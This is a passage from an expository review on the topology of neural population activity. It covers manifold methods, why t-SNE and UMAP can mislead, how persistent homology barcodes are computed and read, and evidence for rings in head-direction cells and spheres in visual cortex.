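In rats doing spatial and non-spatial tasks, Low and colleagues found low-dimensional manifolds on which the task variables changed smoothly. The manifolds had one more dimension than was needed to describe the measured behaviour. Low and colleagues suggest that the extra dimension reflects internal cognitive processes, which would make some of the apparent noise between trials meaningful. Slow drift in a recording could also produce an extra dimension, so this interpretation needs other evidence.

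The same Princeton laboratory later applied MIND to CA1 recordings from seven mice in a virtual-reality maze. Towers appeared on the left and right walls as each mouse ran, and the mouse had to decide which way to turn at the end from its running tally of them. The researchers estimated that the CA1 activity had about four to six dimensions. For four mice in an easier version with towers on only one side, the estimate was 4.2 (95% interval 4.0 to 4.5), significantly lower than in the full task.

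Position and accumulated evidence both varied in an orderly way across the mouse manifold. To test whether evidence mattered beyond its link with facing direction, the researchers predicted the five manifold coordinates at each moment from facing direction and evidence, then repeated this with the evidence values shuffled. Predictions were better with the real evidence values (p = 0.016, two-sided signed-rank test). This is the smallest p-value the test can give with seven animals, so the effect went the same way in every mouse.

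They also ran MIND on the pixels of the virtual-reality video. The resulting manifold varied smoothly with brightness but showed no trace of evidence, which a mouse can track only by remembering earlier towers. The neural manifold varied smoothly with evidence and showed no trace of brightness. This control rules out that the method was just recovering the visual scene.

A conference abstract, *(R)evolving Geometry of Condensed Generalized States in the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, argues that dimensionality-reduction methods tend to overfit the idiosyncrasies of hippocampal data. The abstract introduces a competing technique, but the concern is reasonable. The mouse study partly addresses it. The researchers removed one neuron, fitted the manifold to the rest, and used positions on that manifold to predict the missing neuron's activity in held-out trials. A manifold fitted only to noise would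 fail this test. But the test can't show that the manifold has the right global shape, because a torn or folded map can still predict well locally.

### What t-SNE and UMAP optimise

t-SNE and UMAP are the most familiar neighbour-graph methods, and most of the colourful two-dimensional maps in recent papers come from one or the other. Both try to keep neighbours together, with much less concern for distances between points that aren't neighbours.

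t-SNE first turns distances in the original space into probabilities. For each point i, it calculates

P(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_m exp(−d_im² / 2σ_i²)

where d_ij is the distance between points i and j, and the sum runs over every point except i. It adjusts σ_i so that each point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. Averaging P(j|i) and P(i|j) and dividing by the number of points gives P_ij. In the two-dimensional map, the corresponding Q_ij is proportional to 1/(1 + distance²). t-SNE moves the points to minimise Σ P_ij log(P_ij/Q_ij). A pair with large P_ij adds a heavy cost if the map separates it, while pairs with P_ij near zero add almost nothing to the sum directly and mainly push each other apart.

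UMAP gives each pair a link weight p_ij between 0 and 1 in the original space and a similarity q_ij in the map. Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, write its loss as

−Σ [p_ij log q_ij + (1 − p_ij) log(1 − q_ij)]

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes other pairs apart. UMAP's stronger attraction gives tighter clusters than t-SNE's.

The sharpness of those clusters depends partly on the optimiser. UMAP normally shrinks its step size to zero as it runs. Islam and Fleischer found that keeping the step size constant on the same standard set of handwritten digits raised the average distance between neighbours in the map from 0.56 to 1.71 and made the cluster edges fuzzy. They also found that random starting positions can lead to inconsistent maps, and they reduced this inconsistency by changing the attraction.

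### Why their pictures are weak evidence of shape

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) gives a proof for t-SNE that starts from a simple property of the formula for P(j|i). Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C/2σ_i²). This factor cancels, so the probabilities, and therefore the possible maps, don't change.

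Suppose points are 1 apart within clusters and 3 apart between them. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, gives distances of about 31.64 and 31.76. The clusters are now barely separated, yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same map. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with well-separated clusters, there is another dataset with arbitrarily weak separation and the same possible t-SNE maps. They built one for a standard set of 2,638 blood cells, and its map was practically indistinguishable from the original's.

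This matters for neural recordings because independent noise of variance s² in each of N neurons has a similar effect, adding about 2Ns² to every squared distance. Ignoring that constant helps in finding faint groups, but it also means that a map can show crisp, widely spaced clusters whether the groups are far apart or barely distinguishable.

A single added point can also make clusters disappear from a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues showed this by adding a point at the overall mean of two high-dimensional clusters that t-SNE had separated cleanly. In high dimensions, independent points lie further from each other than from their common mean, so the new point became a close neighbour of nearly every other point. Near-silent time bins could have the same effect in a spike-count table, since two population vectors with few active cells in common are each closer to the zero vector than to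 one another.

UMAP and t-SNE preserve clusters better than continuous shapes. De Bodt and colleagues compared methods on 20,300 cells from lab-grown primate brain tissue, sampled over 120 days of development. The first coordinate of Laplacian eigenmaps followed developmental time, but UMAP and especially t-SNE emphasised separate clusters and did not show the continuous progression. They could also split a ring of neural states into separate clusters.

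Efe and Ozakin (2026), in *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery*, tested Isomap and UMAP on the responses of 110 mouse visual-cortex neurons to striped patterns at six orientations. They reduced the responses to two dimensions and read each one's angle around the centre of the map. The circular correlation between this angle and the true orientation was 0.55 for Isomap and 0.35 for UMAP, even after they tuned both. Their own method, which assumes a circle from the start, reached 0.85. That assumption favours their method in the comparison, and the angle around the centre is a crude measure if the map is lopsided. Still, UMAP's low score is a reason not to treat position in such a map as a measured angle.

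### The case for looking anyway

De Bodt and colleagues defend these maps as tools for exploration, comparable to a microscope. Viewers can notice patterns that nobody thought to test for, and the group's own maps revealed clusters of retracted papers among scientific abstracts, as well as mislabelled and duplicated samples. They add that clustering algorithms get less criticism, even though forcing data into discrete groups can distort it more. The trajectory phase in cingulate cortex is a good neural example of a variable found by looking at the data first, although it became convincing only after decoding and comparisons with speed and time.

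They require a separate, confirmatory test afterwards. A claimed loop should be tested on the population vectors or the neighbour graph, because tears and false crossings in a two-dimensional map carry over into any barcode calculated from it. For grid cells, Gardner and colleagues did this by using UMAP's link weights, rather than positions in a two-dimensional map, as the input to persistent homology.

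## Computing persistent homology and reading a barcode

Persistent homology needs only a table of distances between points, so a researcher can look for a loop in the population vectors without drawing a map first. A set of points has no loops on its own, so we join points that lie within some distance r of each other. If r is very small, no points are joined, and if it is very large, they all merge into one lump. Persistent homology avoids choosing a single r by going through every value and recording the range over which each hole lasts.

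### Joining the points

A simplex is a set of points together with the solid piece they span: a single point, an edge between two points, a filled triangle on three, a solid tetrahedron on four, and so on in higher dimensions. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that also contains every face of its members, so a filled triangle always comes with its edges and corners.

The most common construction is the Vietoris–Rips complex, which *A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces* (Mémoli and Singhal, 2019) develops from scratch. At scale r, the complex's simplices are all the sets of points whose pairwise distances are at most r. Raising r only adds simplices, so the complexes form a growing sequence called a filtration.

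Counting the holes at one scale is linear algebra. The boundary of an edge is its end point minus its starting point, and the boundary of a triangle is its three edges, taken in order around it. A cycle is a combination of edges whose boundary is zero, such as a closed path. Some cycles are boundaries of filled triangles and so enclose nothing. The number of loops is what remains:

β₁ = (number of independent cycles) − (number of those that triangles fill)

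The same subtraction gives the Betti numbers in other dimensions. One dimension lower, it gives the number of separate pieces, β₀, and one dimension higher, it gives the number of enclosed voids, β₂.

### Six points on a circle

If six points are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 1 apart, points two steps apart are √3 (about 1.73) apart, and opposite points are 2 apart, so the complex changes at only three scales.

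Below r = 1 there are six separate pieces, and at r = 1 six edges appear. Five join the pieces into one, and the sixth closes a loop. There are no triangles yet, because any three points include a pair at least √3 apart.

At r = √3 six more edges appear, along with every triangle that contains no opposite points. Each such triangle has one corner from each of the three opposite pairs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The 12 edges contain 12 − 5 = 7 independent cycles. Seven of the triangles fill these cycles, which removes the loop, and the eighth closes the surface of an octahedron, with six corners, 12 edges and eight faces. The octahedron is hollow because any four of the points include an opposite pair, so they can't form a tetrahedron yet. At r = 2 every set of points becomes a simplex and the void fills in.

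The scale at which a hole appears is its birth, the scale at which it fills in is its death, and the difference is its lifetime. In the barcode, each hole is a bar from birth to death. Here, five bars for pieces run from 0 to 1, and a sixth never ends. One loop bar runs from 1 to 1.73, and one void bar runs from 1.73 to 2. A persistence diagram shows the same information as points, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical axis, so short-lived holes are close to the diagonal.

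The void bar is an artefact. A circle encloses no void, but the Rips rule fills a triangle whenever its three edges are short enough, even if there is nothing in the middle. Adding more points doesn't fix this. Adamaszek and Adams (2015), in *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle*, derived the complex for any set of points on a circle, and their formula gives three voids for the ring of 12 points when r is between 1.73 and 1.93. For the whole circle, they proved that the complex becomes a three-dimensional sphere once r spans a third of the circumference, then a five-dimensional one, and so on. Adams, Chowdhury and colleagues (2018), in *Vietoris-Rips Complexes of Regular Polygons*, found spheres of every dimension in the complexes of polygon outlines.

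An analyst who expects a torus is looking for a void and could be misled by a false one. One check is whether the loops and the void exist at the same values of r. A theorem of Hausmann, which Adamaszek and Adams discuss, guarantees that at small enough scales the complex of a smooth closed shape has exactly that shape's holes, and the same holds for a dense enough sample. A well-sampled torus therefore shows two loops and a void together over some range of r, whereas the hexagon's void starts only when its loop ends.

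The Čech complex, a stricter construction, provides another check. It places a ball of radius r/2 around each point and fills a triangle only if the three balls share a point, so its holes are exactly those of the merged balls. For the six points, it has a loop from r = 1 to r = 2 and no void. The Rips complex at scale r contains the Čech complex at r and is contained in the Čech complex at √2 r (Spreemann, Dunn and colleagues, 2018, *Using persistent homology to reveal hidden information in neural data*). A Rips bar whose death is more than √2 (about 1.41) times its birth must therefore reflect a hole in the merged balls. The loop passes this test with a ratio of 1.73, but the void fails with a ratio of 1.15. Passing shows only that the sampled points surround a hole. Null models are needed to test how easily that could happen by chance.

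*The connectivity of Vietoris-Rips complexes of spheres* (2024) reports that the single point and the circle are the only closed, connected manifolds whose Rips barcodes are known at all scales, so there is no complete reference barcode for a torus.

### Betti numbers and what they leave open

| Shape | Pieces (β₀) | Loops (β₁) | Voids (β₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
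| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-torus (three independent angles) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Klein bottle, counting modulo 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Klein bottle, counting modulo 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The 3-torus has one loop for each angle and one void for each pair of angles. It also has a single three-dimensional hole, which the table leaves out.

The Klein bottle has two rows because the counts depend on the coefficients, the numbers by which the computer multiplies simplices when it combines them. Most software uses whole numbers modulo a prime. A Klein bottle is a square with its top and bottom glued together as for a torus, but with its left side flipped before it is glued to the right. On a torus, a path around the edge of the square covers each glued side once forwards and once backwards, so the surface's boundary cancels and it encloses a void. On a Klein bottle, the path covers the flipped side twice in the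 same direction, so the boundary is twice that side. Modulo 2, twice anything is zero, so the computer counts a void. Modulo 3, the boundary isn't zero, so there is no void. Dividing by 2 is also possible modulo 3, so the side itself counts as filled and one loop disappears.

A torus and a Klein bottle have the same Betti numbers when homology is computed modulo 2. Repeating the calculation with another prime distinguishes them, but a sphere with two separate rings attached has the same Betti numbers as a torus whatever the coefficients, with one piece, two loops and one void. The right Betti numbers are therefore evidence for a torus, but ruling out the alternatives requires further evidence.

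The counts still detect differences that a direct comparison of distances can miss. Brown and Farivar (2025), in *The topology of representational geometry*, simulated 1,000 points on a torus and flattened them onto a ring-shaped band, which has only one loop. The pairwise distances before and after flattening had a rank correlation of 0.986. Neuroscientists often use this kind of correlation to decide whether two brain areas represent stimuli in the same way.

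### Stability and outliers

Small errors in the data cause only small changes in the barcode. To make this precise, mathematicians match the bars of one barcode with those of another. A matched pair costs the larger of the two shifts in its endpoints, and an unmatched bar costs half its lifetime. The bottleneck distance is the largest cost under the best possible matching. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, give the bound for Rips barcodes:

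bottleneck distance ≤ 2 × Gromov–Hausdorff distance

The Gromov–Hausdorff distance measures how far two sets of points are from having the same pairwise distances. If noise changes each pairwise distance by at most ε, the endpoints of matched bars move by at most ε, and only bars with lifetimes of at most 2ε can appear or vanish. The hexagon's loop has a lifetime of 0.73, so it survives if every distance changes by less than about 0.36, which is guaranteed when no point moves by more than 0.18.

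The theorem's bound depends on the largest error, so one bad point can make it useless. For example, a seventh point at the centre of the hexagon is exactly 1 away from all the others, so at r = 1 six triangles fill the loop at the moment it appears, and the loop's lifetime drops from 0.73 to zero. On a densely sampled ring, the same point would make the loop die at 1 instead of 1.73. *An Introduction to Multiparameter Persistence* (2022) shows a similar case in which a few added points erase a long loop bar. In neural data, a near-silent population vector can have this effect if it is roughly equally far from every state on the ring.

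Discarding points in sparse neighbourhoods helps, but it requires choosing a density cutoff, and a single cutoff may not suit the whole cloud. *An Introduction to Multiparameter Persistence* describes an alternative that varies both the distance and the density threshold. However, a two-parameter filtration generally has no barcode, because the method for splitting holes into separate bars works only with a single parameter.

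### From a loop to an angle for every moment

A loop bar indicates that a ring may exist, but it doesn't show where each population vector lies on it. *Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates* (de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2009; expanded version with Dmitriy Morozov, 2011) showed how to compute that position using cohomology, which assigns numbers to simplices and gives the same barcode as homology.

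Suppose every edge from a to b has a number α(ab), with the sign reversed in the opposite direction. This assignment is a cocycle if the numbers add up to zero around every filled triangle. Giving each point a height f and each edge the difference f(b) − f(a) produces a cocycle, but its numbers add up to zero around every closed path. Detecting a hole requires a cocycle whose numbers have a non-zero total around it.

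In the hexagon, number the points 0 to 5 and let the edge from 5 to 0 carry 1 and all the others carry 0. One trip around the ring gives a total of 1, so α counts complete turns, much as crossing the date line counts days. But it puts the whole turn on a single edge. The next step spreads it out by choosing a number f for each point to minimise

Σ [α(ab) + f(b) − f(a)]²

over all edges. The solution is f = j/6 for point j, which leaves 1/6 on every edge. Ignoring whole turns and multiplying by 360 degrees puts point j at 60j degrees.

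α has to consist of whole numbers so that two routes to the same point can disagree only by complete turns, which don't change the angle. However, a barcode needs coefficients that allow division, and whole numbers don't. De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson therefore compute modulo a prime such as 47 and convert back, replacing each remainder with the equivalent whole number closest to zero, so that 46 becomes −1. A small prime makes this step harder because different whole numbers become the same remainder, as 1 and −1 do modulo 2. If the converted numbers no longer cancel around every triangle, a further calculation repairs them, though none of the examples in their 2009 paper needed it. In rare cases, a twist like the Klein bottle's blocks the conversion, and a different prime fixes that.

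The method was tested on shapes with known angles. For 400 noisy points around a circle, the long-lived loop gave angles very close to the true ones. A short-lived loop in the same data wrapped around a small gap, and most of its angles bunched together. For 657 images of a rotating cube, each with 120,000 numbers, the method recovered the rotation from 50 selected images and then filled in the angles for the others.

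On a torus, the method gives two angles for each point. Plotted against each other, they fill the whole square because every combination of angles occurs. For two circles that touch or lie apart, one angle varies while the other barely changes, so the plot forms a cross. The plot would also distinguish a torus from a sphere with two rings attached, which has the same Betti numbers. The two angles need not be the natural ones. If θ₁ and θ₂ describe a torus, θ₁ and θ₁ + θ₂ describe it equally well, so an analyst may have to recombine the angles before comparing them with behaviour.

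The scale at which the analyst reads off the cocycle also matters, because a point with no edges at that scale gets an arbitrary angle (*Subsampling, aligning, and averaging to find circular coordinates in recurrent time series*, 2024). A newer method, tested on head-direction recordings in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026), starts from candidate angles, such as a measured heading, and selects those that wind around the detected loops. It can also flag a loop that no candidate explains, but it still requires a strong loop in the barcode.

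### Cost, thinning and software

The number of simplices grows rapidly with the number of points. *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020) notes that n points can form up to "n choose k + 1" simplices of dimension k. Finding where voids fill in requires tetrahedra, and 1,000 points can form 41 billion of them. Ten minutes of data in tenth-of-a-second bins gives 6,000 points, which can form 54 trillion. The basic algorithm's worst-case running time grows as the cube of the number of simplices, so doubling the number of points could multiply the time by about 4,000.

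Real programs do far better than that. The standard one is Ripser, by Ulrich Bauer, which computes cohomology because that is faster for Rips complexes. *Ripser* (2019) describes its shortcuts, such as pairing some births and deaths without any matrix work. Ripser can also stop early once some point lies within r of every other, because the complex is then a solid cone over that point and has no holes left. *RedZeD* (2026), which introduces a competitor, still uses Ripser as the benchmark for speed and memory.

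GUDHI is a broader library, written in C++ with Python and R versions. *Stability of 0-dimensional persistent homology in enriched and sparsified point clouds* (2025) uses it to build several kinds of complex and measure bottleneck distances. The *CANNs* (2026) toolkit, which is for neuroscientists, also computes angles, one for head-direction cells and two for grid cells.

Even with fast software, most recordings need thinning. A common method picks a starting point and then repeatedly adds the point furthest from those already picked. If every original point ends up within ε of a selected one, the stability theorem guarantees that no bar endpoint moves by more than 2ε. Random thinning has no such guarantee. But the furthest point is often an outlier, so this method works best after removing outliers. *Sparse Circular Coordinates via Principal ℤ-Bundles* (2018) reduced one dataset to 50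 selected points, 5% of the total, and extended the angles from those to all the others.

### Complexes whose points are neurons

The same mathematics works when the points are neurons instead of moments. Curto's argument that joint firing can reveal an obstacle in a box uses a complex of this kind, with a point for each place cell, an edge for each pair of overlapping place fields, a filled triangle for any three fields that share a common area, and so on. How much joint firing should count as an overlap is unclear in a real recording, so Spreemann and colleagues use persistent homology to examine every threshold.

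According to Spreemann and colleagues, Carina Curto and Vladimir Itskov were the first to apply algebraic topology to neural data. In *Cell groups reveal structure of stimulus space* (2008), they simulated place cells and listed which groups fired together. From that list alone, they recovered the holes in the environment. They also built a map of positions, accurate up to an overall scale, that they could use to track the animal. This showed that joint firing contains this spatial information under idealised conditions.

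A table recording whether each neuron is active or silent in each time bin defines two complexes. One has neurons as its points and fills in a set of neurons whenever they are all active in the same bin. The other has time bins as its points and fills in a set of bins whenever some neuron is active in all of them. Dowker proved in 1952 that the two complexes have the same holes, so either neurons or time bins can serve as the points. Chazal and colleagues extend their stability result to complexes of this type.

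In *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations*, Giusti, Pastalkova, Curto and Itskov (2015) rank all pairs of cells from most to least correlated and add edges in that order, filling in every group of cells whose members are all linked. At each step they count the holes in each dimension, and the counts for one dimension form a Betti curve. The curves depend only on the ranking, so they don't change if an unknown nonlinearity distorts every correlation but keeps the order, whereas the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix do.

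A random ranking of pairwise correlations produces many holes, with more in higher dimensions. A ranking based on distances between points in ordinary space produces far fewer, and their number falls as the dimension increases. Giusti and colleagues found this second pattern in the hippocampus of rats exploring an open space. It also appeared while the rats ran in a wheel and during REM sleep, when position in a room can't be driving the cells. They concluded that the hippocampal circuit itself shapes these correlations.

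The curves alone don't establish that conclusion. Few holes rule out a random table, but a table with no spatial structure can also produce few holes. Suppose each pair's correlation were just the product of two numbers, one for each cell's general tendency to fire with the rest. The cell with the largest number would then link to every other cell that has any links, so the complex would be a solid cone plus some isolated points, with no loops or voids.

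A known variable can also hide an unknown one. To address this, Spreemann and colleagues fit a statistical model that predicts each cell's spikes from measured variables, such as position, then remove that contribution and build the complex from what remains. In simulations, the barcode then gave information about the shape of the variable left out of the model. However, any part of the position signal that the model fails to capture stays in the remainder and can be mistaken for a new variable.

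## Rings in head-direction cells and spheres in visual cortex

Head-direction cells are the easiest real neurons to test these methods on. Models from the 1990s had predicted a ring for this circuit, and researchers can check the angles they recover against the direction the animal is facing, as measured by a camera. In visual cortex, the expected shape and the variables behind it are much less certain.

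### Fitting a loop to the cloud

SPUD (spline parameterization for unsupervised decoding) uses persistent homology to identify the shape of the cloud, then fits a curve of that shape through it. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, MIT and other universities introduced it in 2019. They applied it to existing recordings from seven mice, made during foraging in an open box and during sleep. The recorded cells were in the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus, a region deep in the brain with many head-direction cells. They kept every thalamic cell whatever its tuning, so the ring was not a result of selecting cells that respond to heading.

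They counted spikes in one-second bins, took the square roots of the counts, reduced the resulting point cloud to ten dimensions with Isomap, and used Ripser to find its topology. In one waking session, one loop persisted from a scale of about 16 to about 43. This ratio of about 2.7 is well above the √2 needed to rule out an artefact of the Rips construction. They found no sign of a torus.

The next step was to fit a closed loop, this time to data with 100-millisecond smoothing and usually only three dimensions. The loop has 12 anchor points joined by straight segments. The anchors start at the centres of clusters in the data, and the program then moves them to minimise

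(total distance from the data points to the loop) × (length of the loop)

The second factor discourages the loop from making detours to reach stray points.

Distance along the loop then becomes an angle. If the loop is 40 units long, a population vector whose nearest point on the loop is 10 units from the start gets an angle of 90 degrees. The researchers rotated and, if necessary, reversed the angles to match the measured heading, but they didn't stretch any part of the ring to improve the fit.

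In three of the seven mice, the root-mean-square error was below 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), compared with about 104 degrees for random guessing. The main analyses of these mice used 37, 10 and 22 cells. The SPUD team attribute the poorer decoding in the other four mice to having too few cells. Isomap could have distorted the shape before the fit. Fitting the loop in the full space instead worked slightly better in two of the three mice, although it occasionally failed.

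### What is left after the angle

The decoded angle described the spikes better than the measured heading: in one session it accounted for about 94% of the covariance between cells, against 75%. This may be partly because the mouse's internal sense of direction differs from where its head is pointing. But part of the advantage is automatic, because the angle is decoded from the same spikes it is used to explain, and with so few cells, each one noticeably affects the angle. A fairer comparison would predict each cell's spikes from an angle decoded from all the other cells.

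The researchers also simulated spikes from cells that followed only the decoded angle, with independent noise in each cell. The simulated cloud closely matched the real one, so noise was enough to explain the ring's thickness. They concluded that these thalamic cells encode only heading while the mouse is awake, down to the noise level of the recordings, though a weaker signal could still be present.

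Rybakken, Baas and Dunn (2017), in *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction*, looked more directly for further variables. They used recordings from the same seven mice, so the ring they found is a check on the method, not a replication in new animals. They also included cells from the postsubiculum, a cortical area that contains head-direction cells.

They first smoothed the neural activity with a wide, one-second kernel to suppress fast rhythms and reduced it to six principal components. They then thinned and denoised each session's 70,000 or more time points to 100. They computed circular coordinates from the longest-lived loop in the barcode and gave each remaining time point the angle of the nearest of those 100. To sharpen the result, they kept only the cells tuned to the decoded angle and repeated the analysis with a 250-millisecond kernel. This second pass doesn't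 use the measured heading, but it would also strengthen a false loop, because it selects cells by their tuning to whatever angle the first pass decoded.

The standard least-squares step for circular coordinates often failed on these recordings because the points were spread unevenly around the ring. For example, a ring might have six equal segments, with ten parallel links across each of five segments and a single link across the sixth. Stretching the single link increases only one term in the sum of squares, so the least-squares solution gives it two-thirds of the full turn, 240 degrees instead of 60. The points on the other five segments are squeezed into the remaining 120 degrees. Rybakken and colleagues fixed this by giving more weight to links that many of the shortest routes around the ring cross.

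Their decoded angle followed the measured heading closely. In one session they found 90 periods, averaging two seconds each, when the decoded angle explained the spikes better than the measured heading did. The direction of the mismatch varied with the mouse's position in the box, which is hard to explain as random drift. The environment may have distorted the mouse's sense of direction, or the cells may follow something close to heading, such as gaze. Camera error could also account for some of the mismatch.

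They then predicted each cell's spikes from the decoded angle, subtracted the predictions and searched the remainder for more loops. They found none, but the largest eigenvalue of the remainder's covariance matrix was above the range they got by shifting each cell's remaining activity in time. This leftover dimension varied with running speed and with how fast the head was turning, and running speed was the better predictor for most cells. Speed runs from slow to fast without wrapping around, so it has no hole for cohomology to detect. The SPUD team suspect that the extra dimension came from the postsubicular cells, which they had excluded.

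More recently, *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* also tested its method on postsubicular cells. The preferred directions of seven cells can be arranged around a circle in 360 possible orders, ignoring rotations and reversals. The method built a candidate angle for each order and picked the correct one from the point cloud alone.

### Sleep and the case for an attractor

A ring in activity recorded during waking could come from the circuit's own connections or from its inputs, so the sleep recordings are the most important part of the SPUD study.

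During REM sleep, when the cells receive no external information about heading, their activity lay on almost the same ring as in waking. The decoded angle moved around it like a random walk. In one mouse, the average squared change in angle grew by about 1.1 square radians per second, a typical drift of about 60 degrees in the first second. This growth was 20 to 50 times faster than in a model network with independent noise in each cell, because such noise mostly pushes the state off the ring rather than along it. The researchers infer that the fluctuations arrive through the input that normally signals how fast the head is turning. This seems plausible, but the inference depends on the model.

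In non-REM sleep, the long bar representing the loop disappeared from the barcode. The point cloud had become a cone, with almost no firing at the tip and the ring seen during waking around part of the rim. Angle around the cone still behaved like heading, except close to the tip, and distance from the tip followed the overall firing rate. The heading code was therefore still present, but an analyst relying on the barcode alone would have missed it.

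The SPUD paper argues that the ring is an attractor. The ring's persistence in REM sleep is good evidence that the brain can generate these states without directional input. The paper also reports that equal distances along the ring correspond to equal turns of the head, as a circuit that adds up turning speed would require. This spacing is weaker evidence, because cells with evenly spread preferred directions and similar tuning curves would produce it even if they only copied an input.

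Their evidence that states return to the ring comes from the direction of movement through the cloud. They divided the space into small boxes and averaged the movements of the states in each. On the ring, movements in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Off the ring, the average movement was larger and tended to point back towards it. However, spike-count noise could produce some of this flow. If noise makes a state look far from the ring in one time bin, the state will probably look closer in the next, even if the circuit has corrected nothing. A much stronger test would be to push the circuit off the ring, which these experiments didn't do.

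Even if there is an attractor, it need not be in the thalamus, because the dynamics could depend on connections with other regions, as the SPUD paper acknowledges.

### Why vision might give a sphere

Many neurons in primary visual cortex (V1) respond best to stripes of a particular orientation and spatial frequency, which is how finely spaced the stripes are. Orientation is periodic, because stripes look the same after half a turn. Spatial frequency runs from coarse to fine and doesn't wrap around, so the two variables together suggest a cylinder rather than a torus.

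Bressloff and Cowan, in *A spherical model for orientation and spatial frequency tuning*, explain how the ends of the cylinder might close. In cats and monkeys, preferred orientation changes smoothly across the surface of V1 except at points called pinwheels, where all the orientations meet. Imaging in cats suggested that the highest and lowest preferred frequencies tend to be at pinwheels. If orientation stops mattering at both extremes, each end of the cylinder shrinks to a point and the result is a sphere. Frequency p becomes an angle measured from one pole,

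θ = 180° × log(p/p_min) / log(p_max/p_min)

and orientation, doubled so that half a turn covers the full circle, becomes longitude. If the finest stripes are 16 times as fine as the coarsest, stripes four times as fine as the coarsest fall on the equator.

This model describes how cells' preferences are organised, and it predicts a sphere in the point cloud only if each stimulus activates a small patch of neighbouring preferences and the stimuli cover the full range of both variables. Bressloff and Cowan warn that the imaging data are noisy and that some conclusions about the frequency map and pinwheels are controversial.

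### Five neurons at a time

In 2008, Singh, Memoli and colleagues reported in *Topological analysis of population activity in visual cortex* that activity in macaque V1 was consistent with a sphere. They recorded with arrays of about 100 electrodes while the monkeys watched film clips, and again without a visual stimulus. Each condition lasted 20 to 30 minutes.

They analysed small point clouds, cutting the recordings into ten-second segments and keeping only the five fastest-firing neurons in each. With 50-millisecond bins, each segment gave 200 points in five dimensions. They then built complexes on 35 well-spread landmark points, using the remaining points to decide which landmarks to join, and counted the holes at a chosen scale.

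The most common results were a single piece with one loop, as for a circle, or one void, as for a sphere. *Algebraic Topology and Neuroscientific Data* (Carlsson, 2009) reports that circles and spheres were about equally common without a stimulus, while circles were much more common during the films. Simulated neurons with random Poisson firing rarely produced either shape, with a chance below 0.5% of a loop or void bar longer than 30% of the cloud's diameter.

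The mixture of shapes doesn't rule out a sphere, because a ten-second segment might include few states near the poles, leaving a band around the equator, which has one loop. Orientation alone would also give a loop, so the circles don't favour a sphere. The five neurons could change from one segment to the next, so the clouds were not repeated samples of one population. Spike counts in such short bins are also very noisy.

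The simulations rule out purely random firing as an explanation, though shared changes in excitability could still create holes. More importantly, nobody has tested whether position on the supposed sphere corresponds to orientation and spatial frequency in these recordings. In the workflow of the *CANNs* toolkit, a hole is only a candidate until the coordinates decoded from it track something measurable, as they do for the head-direction ring.

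### Larger recordings in mice

Beshkov, Fyhn and colleagues (2024), in *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex*, used public recordings of up to 50,000 V1 neurons at once. Mice saw images at random angles from 0 to 360 degrees. The images included several kinds of striped pattern and a picture of Minnie Mouse, and three to six mice saw each kind. The researchers averaged the responses in bins of about 3 degrees, which gave roughly 120 points around a full turn.

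With Euclidean distance, most of the barcodes indicated three or more loops. With geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path through a neighbour graph as in Isomap, all but one indicated a single circle, and the exception, from a low-contrast stimulus, indicated two. The choice of distance matters because tuning is narrow. Once two angles are further apart than the tuning width, the Euclidean distance between the responses to them stops growing, and noise largely determines which distant points join first. Geodesic distance keeps growing around the ring, so the central hole stays open for longer.

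This result is solid but less surprising than the ring in the thalamus, which SPUD found in moment-by-moment activity without using the heading. Beshkov and colleagues averaged the responses at each known angle, which guarantees a closed curve if the averages change smoothly with angle. Their analysis shows that the curve doesn't cross itself badly enough to lose its hole.

The choice of cells also changed what the circle represented. The activity of cells that responded equally to angles 180 degrees apart still formed a circle, but went around it twice for each full turn of the image. When the researchers used only half the range of angles, these cells still gave a complete circle, while the circle from direction-selective cells broke open. A loop bar therefore doesn't show which angle a population encodes. Yoon and colleagues address this by matching loops between populations. In a simulated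 visual system, they correctly matched a loop in orientation-tuned cells with one of three loops in the cells that supplied their input.

Recovering the circle required about 1,000 neurons and more than 60 angles, even with geodesic distance. Beshkov and colleagues criticise the macaque study for using five cells, and an earlier study of several mouse visual areas for using only eight directions of movement. The mouse study often found circles, but it also found more complicated shapes that are hard to trust with so few directions.

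None of this directly tests the sphere, because the images in each set varied only in angle, not spatial frequency. Other recent studies address different questions. *Geometry of spiking patterns in early visual cortex* compares the timing of spikes in macaque V1 and the neighbouring area V2, and finds a common geometry rather than a particular set of holes. *Zigzag Persistence of Neural Responses to Time-Varying Stimuli* (Gardinazzi, Ansuini and colleagues, 2026) follows loops from frame to frame as mice watch videos, but doesn't focus on voids.

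A proper test for a sphere would vary orientation and spatial frequency together. Sixty angles around a circle are 6 degrees apart, and covering a sphere at the same spacing takes about 1,150 points. The 35 landmarks in the macaque study would be about 34 degrees apart on a sphere. Modern imaging can record enough neurons for such an experiment, but the experiment would work best in cats or monkeys, because the argument for a sphere depends on the pinwheels in their visual cortex.

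## The torus in grid-cell activity

The evidence for a torus in grid-cell activity is much stronger than the evidence for a sphere in visual cortex. The hexagonal firing pattern predicts a torus, and Gardner and colleagues found one in the same rats during exploration and sleep. It is much less clear what we can infer from the torus about the circuit's wiring.

### From spikes to a barcode

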